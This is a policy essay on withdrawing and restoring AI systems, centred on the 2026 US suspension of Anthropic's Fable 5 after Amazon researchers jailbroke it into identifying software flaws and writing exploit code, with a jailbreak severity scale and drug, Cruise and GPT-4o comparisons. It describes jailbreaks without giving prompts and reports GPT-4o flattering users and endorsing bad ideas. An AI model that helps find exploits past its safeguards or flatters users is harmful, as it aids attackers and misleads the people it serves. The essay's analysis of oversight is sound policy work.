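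- In a *return to a restricted tier*, only approved users keep access, as happened with Microsoft's face recognition service in 2022.
- In a *full withdrawal*, nobody outside the developer can use the system.

A developer can do any of these with a hosted model, because every request passes through servers it controls, but it can't do them reliably once it has published the weights. It can delete the download page, release a safer version and ask people to switch, but anyone who saved the original file can keep running it, and someone planning an attack has the most reason to do so. Revoking the licence only affects people who choose to comply. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a hosted model to everyone.

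Even with a hosted model, a reversal can't take back an exploit that a criminal has already obtained.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within two days, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly reported the finding to the company.

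*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the finding when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June, during a call he had scheduled with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

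On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about how much time the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning that the government saw a threat to national security. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that officials told Politico they had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

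At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company now needed a licence, "until further notice", to give any foreign national access to either model. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

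Anthropic restored the models in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners. The group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained offline until after the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened it worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners waited longer for access to Mythos 5.

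### What changed in between

The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also raised more false alarms. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might still answer, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government forced the model offline.

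Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with officials and other companies on a voluntary standard for the industry.

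According to Sobhan (2026), Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models because the company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Was the order justified?

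Anthropic's best argument is that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company tested less capable models on the same task, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk, and taking Fable 5 offline did not protect anyone from it.

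Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and didn't publish how many attempts each model needed. The comparison also covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers found. Even if those flaws were minor, finding them showed that the technique could get past Fable 5's safeguards. To answer the government's worry fully, Anthropic would have had to show that the same technique couldn't make Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss. It said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but that claim covers only the reported results, and a determined attacker might have got more.

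The government gave several reasons, and they don't all support the same remedy. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. An official also argued that other models on the market posed less risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

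In his letter, Lutnick raised officials' separate fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. It was unclear who the group was or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

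Trust was already low by then. About two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The organisation may have been the South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

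The jailbreak can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted that model's cybersecurity safeguards for its partners, so they had none to bypass. Fear of foreign access explains it much better. But the new classifier did nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service from opening an account, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world. The commitment to report malicious activity helps a little. On the public evidence, the government imposed the order because of both the jailbreak and foreign access, and lifted it after Anthropic had clearly fixed only the jailbreak.

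Judging officials only by what they learned later would be unfair. On 12 June they knew that a capable partner had got past the safeguards within two days of launch, and UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. If losing Fable 5 cost its users $20 million a day and a serious bypass would cause $500 million of damage a day, switching the model off would be worthwhile as long as the chance that the bypass was serious exceeded 4 percent. An official could in good faith have estimated a higher chance than that on Friday evening.

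The same comparison gives a different result a few days later. Anthropic had said publicly on the first night that other models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could have checked this quickly. Once it had, the chance that this particular bypass was serious should have dropped sharply, while the daily harm to users stayed the same. But by Tuesday 16 June, talks in Washington between Anthropic's technical staff and officials had stalled, and the controls were still in place.

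A suspension of Fable 5 for a few days seems defensible, but an open-ended order does not, unless the government had evidence of foreign access that it has never published. Oddly, the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment, according to a person close to Anthropic.

Anthropic could have handled it better too. It had justified the launch partly by promising to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. When a partner reported a bypass, Anthropic should have blocked it rather than argue that it was harmless, even if blocking it meant more false alarms for a week. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls. That word is too strong if the flaws were as minor as Anthropic found, but the company had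 given officials a reason to wonder how it would respond to a worse one.

The order's legal basis was doubtful as well. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies, and an export control expert said the department had never used that power before. Specialists pointed out that people use these models remotely, which the export regulations don't cover. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court settled the question before the government lifted the controls.

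Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. That position is reasonable, but it leaves open which facts would justify blocking a release.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners tried to answer this with a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the early draft that Anthropic published at the start of July, assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

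1. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
2. *Breadth* is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
3. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if they think it understates the danger, for example because the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

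Mitchell (2026) summarises Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack scores CJS-4, while getting a model to repeat a database attack from common tutorials scores CJS-0. In another example, a jailbreak that found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

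The Amazon bypass would also score zero if we accept Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If an official disagreed and gave it one point for capability gain, the other three scores would then count. Discoverability would probably be zero, because Amazon reported the technique privately. Breadth might be low, because the report covered few flaws, and ease of weaponisation could be fairly high if the prompting was simple. The total would probably still fall well short of critical, so even that official would have struggled to justify a worldwide shutdown using this scale.

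That conclusion is a little convenient for Anthropic, which helped write the scale after the dispute and made its own main defence the deciding factor. The choice is still sensible, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do doesn't justify an emergency response. But assessors have to judge capability gain first, and it is the hardest of the four factors to measure. They need to know what a skilled user could produce with the technique and to test the alternatives fairly.

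The baseline also changes as other developers release models. In June, a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write exploits as well as Mythos Preview does would have scored high. After Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in late August, an assessor could argue that attackers already had that ability and score the jailbreak much lower. One careless release can lower the standard for everyone, as with marginal risk in general.

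In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a very similar scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* reports that the scheme scores four factors from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The score for capability gain now sets a maximum as well as a minimum for the final rating. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through their ordinary procedures. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum also plans to test the scheme on different jailbreaks.

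A shared severity scale would have let Amodei and Bessent argue in more precise terms in June, but it wouldn't have settled what they should do. Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, but the July draft doesn't specify a level at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should order the developer to do so.

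### Two drugs that came back

Drug regulators have had to decide both when to take a product off the market and when to let it return. In November 2004 the FDA gave accelerated approval to natalizumab (Tysabri), a treatment for multiple sclerosis. On 28 February 2005 the manufacturers suspended sales after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. One of the two had died, and both had taken natalizumab together with another drug that acts on the immune system.

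The manufacturers then had doctors re-examine about 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. They found one more case, in a patient with Crohn's disease who had died with a different diagnosis. This put the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000 after about 18 months of treatment. In June 2006 the FDA let the drug return, with these conditions:

- Doctors should generally prescribe it on its own, not alongside other drugs that suppress the immune system.
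- Prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH.
- Doctors had to check patients three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.

Patients continued to develop PML. By the end of February 2012, doctors had confirmed 212 cases among 99,571 treated patients, or about 2.1 per 1,000, twice the earlier estimate. But researchers had also learned that the risk is higher with longer treatment, with past use of immunosuppressants, and above all in patients who carry antibodies to the virus that causes PML. In 2012 the FDA cleared a test for those antibodies, so doctors could steer high-risk patients towards other drugs. Natalizumab was still on the market in 2025, and TOUCH, by then a REMS, was still in force.

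The FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex) for women with irritable bowel syndrome in February 2000, and Glaxo Wellcome withdrew it that November. By then the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, 49 of ischaemic colitis (damage to the bowel from poor blood flow) and 21 of severe constipation. Three of the patients had died. Unlike multiple sclerosis, irritable bowel syndrome doesn't cripple or kill people, so a much smaller risk could outweigh the benefit of treating it.

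But many patients said nothing else had worked for them and campaigned to get alosetron back. In June 2002 the FDA approved its return, but only for women with severe symptoms for whom other treatments had failed. They started on a lower dose, their doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme, and doctor and patient both signed an agreement about the risks. The FDA later relaxed these rules. The drug remains on sale for the same group.

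Both drugs came back for fewer patients than had lost access to them, under new conditions based on the harm doctors had seen. Fable 5 came back for everyone, with a fix for one bypass technique. That can be proportionate if the bypass was minor. But if the officials' fears were well founded, the drug cases suggest returning Fable 5 in stages, at first only to users whose identity Anthropic had checked.

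The drug and AI cases differ in what investigators can count. The FDA could examine the records of sick patients, and it knew roughly how many people had taken each drug. In June the government published no case of anyone using the Amazon technique to cause harm. A regulator that waits for as many AI incidents as there were injured patients, 70, may wait too long, since a single incident could disable a power grid. It has to act partly on test results, which makes it more important to agree beforehand on how to interpret them.

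### California suspends Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service on 24 October. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, both of which state regulations already listed as grounds for suspension. The DMV said Cruise initially showed it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm that investigated for the company later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection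 problems at some meetings, and that they had failed to point out the dragging.

The DMV started with a weaker measure. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 by night while the DMV investigated. Even in October, it let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a human safety driver, so the company could keep collecting evidence. Other operators kept their permits.

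The DMV also told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but set no end date for the suspension. Stating the requirements didn't guarantee that Cruise would be reinstated. It went back to testing with safety drivers in 2024 but never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

Cruise was suspended and Anthropic lost the right to sell a model, in both cases partly because officials had stopped trusting the company. California's written rules allowed suspension for misleading the regulator, so Cruise knew the rule and could dispute the facts. Anthropic could not cite any rule under which it would lose the right to sell a model for playing down a jailbreak.

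### OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o

Developers also reverse their own releases. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing bad ideas and encouraging angry or impulsive decisions. People complained within days. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

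OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. It afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a launch.

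This reversal was easy because OpenAI still had the version that users had been happy with a week before. Users lost little by going back, so the company didn't need much proof before acting. Anthropic's customers could also go back to Opus 4.8 in June, but those who had moved work to Fable 5 because Opus could not do it had no real replacement.

A rollback helps less when the old version shares the fault. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on every version of a model, restoring the previous version will not stop it, and the developer has to tighten its safeguards or restrict access instead.

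### What a demotion rule needs

A rule for taking a system back needs a *trigger*, a definite finding that requires someone to act. In June the trigger was a remark on a phone call about another subject. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a later universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. That sounds worse than what Amazon reported, but the government is not known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw Sol.

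Before acting against a developer over an attack that worked on its model, officials should try the same attack on rival models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how testers ran the same attacks on four leading models. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest.

People are also less likely to report problems when they can't predict what will cause a system to be withdrawn. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. A researcher who expects a private report to shut down a product may hesitate to send it.

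The *response* should match the finding, and developers could agree on it in advance. The schedule below is one way to do this:

| Finding | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak gives attackers nothing new | Repair it in an ordinary update | The repair |
| It gives new help with a narrow task | Block that kind of request at once, accepting more false alarms | A better classifier that also stops variations of the technique |
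| It gives new help with many dangerous tasks | Limit the affected capability to vetted users | New attack tests by outsiders |
| Attackers are using it to cause severe harm, and nothing milder stops them | Withdraw the model | New attack tests, then a gradual return that starts with vetted users |

The Amazon bypass would have fallen into the first row, or the second if officials doubted Anthropic's comparison. If nobody yet knows how severe a finding is, the rule could allow an emergency suspension of, say, 72 hours. Whoever ordered the suspension would then have to place the finding in one of the rows or lift the suspension.

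Users need *notice*. When an emergency rules out advance notice, the developer can still tell them on the same day what has stopped working, why, which model to use instead and when to expect more news. Anthropic explained as much as it could on 12 June, but it didn't know the details of the government's concern. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, though a British member of parliament said hospitals had been using it. Withdrawing a model after a year in general use would do far more damage, and a developer might need to keep it running for hospitals and other essential services while shutting out everyone else.

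The developer also needs to be told what it must do to have the system released again. Lutnick's June letter explained how to apply for an export licence, but without the details of his concern, Anthropic couldn't tell from it what would satisfy him. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what steps Anthropic had taken to get even the partial return of 26 June. Other companies therefore can't learn from the case what they would have to do.

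The terms of the return have the same fault. The Commerce Department can restore the controls if "circumstances change", which could mean a second jailbreak, a stronger Chinese model or a new quarrel with Anthropic. A hospital deciding whether to build on Fable 5 cannot judge how likely any of these is to make the model unavailable again.
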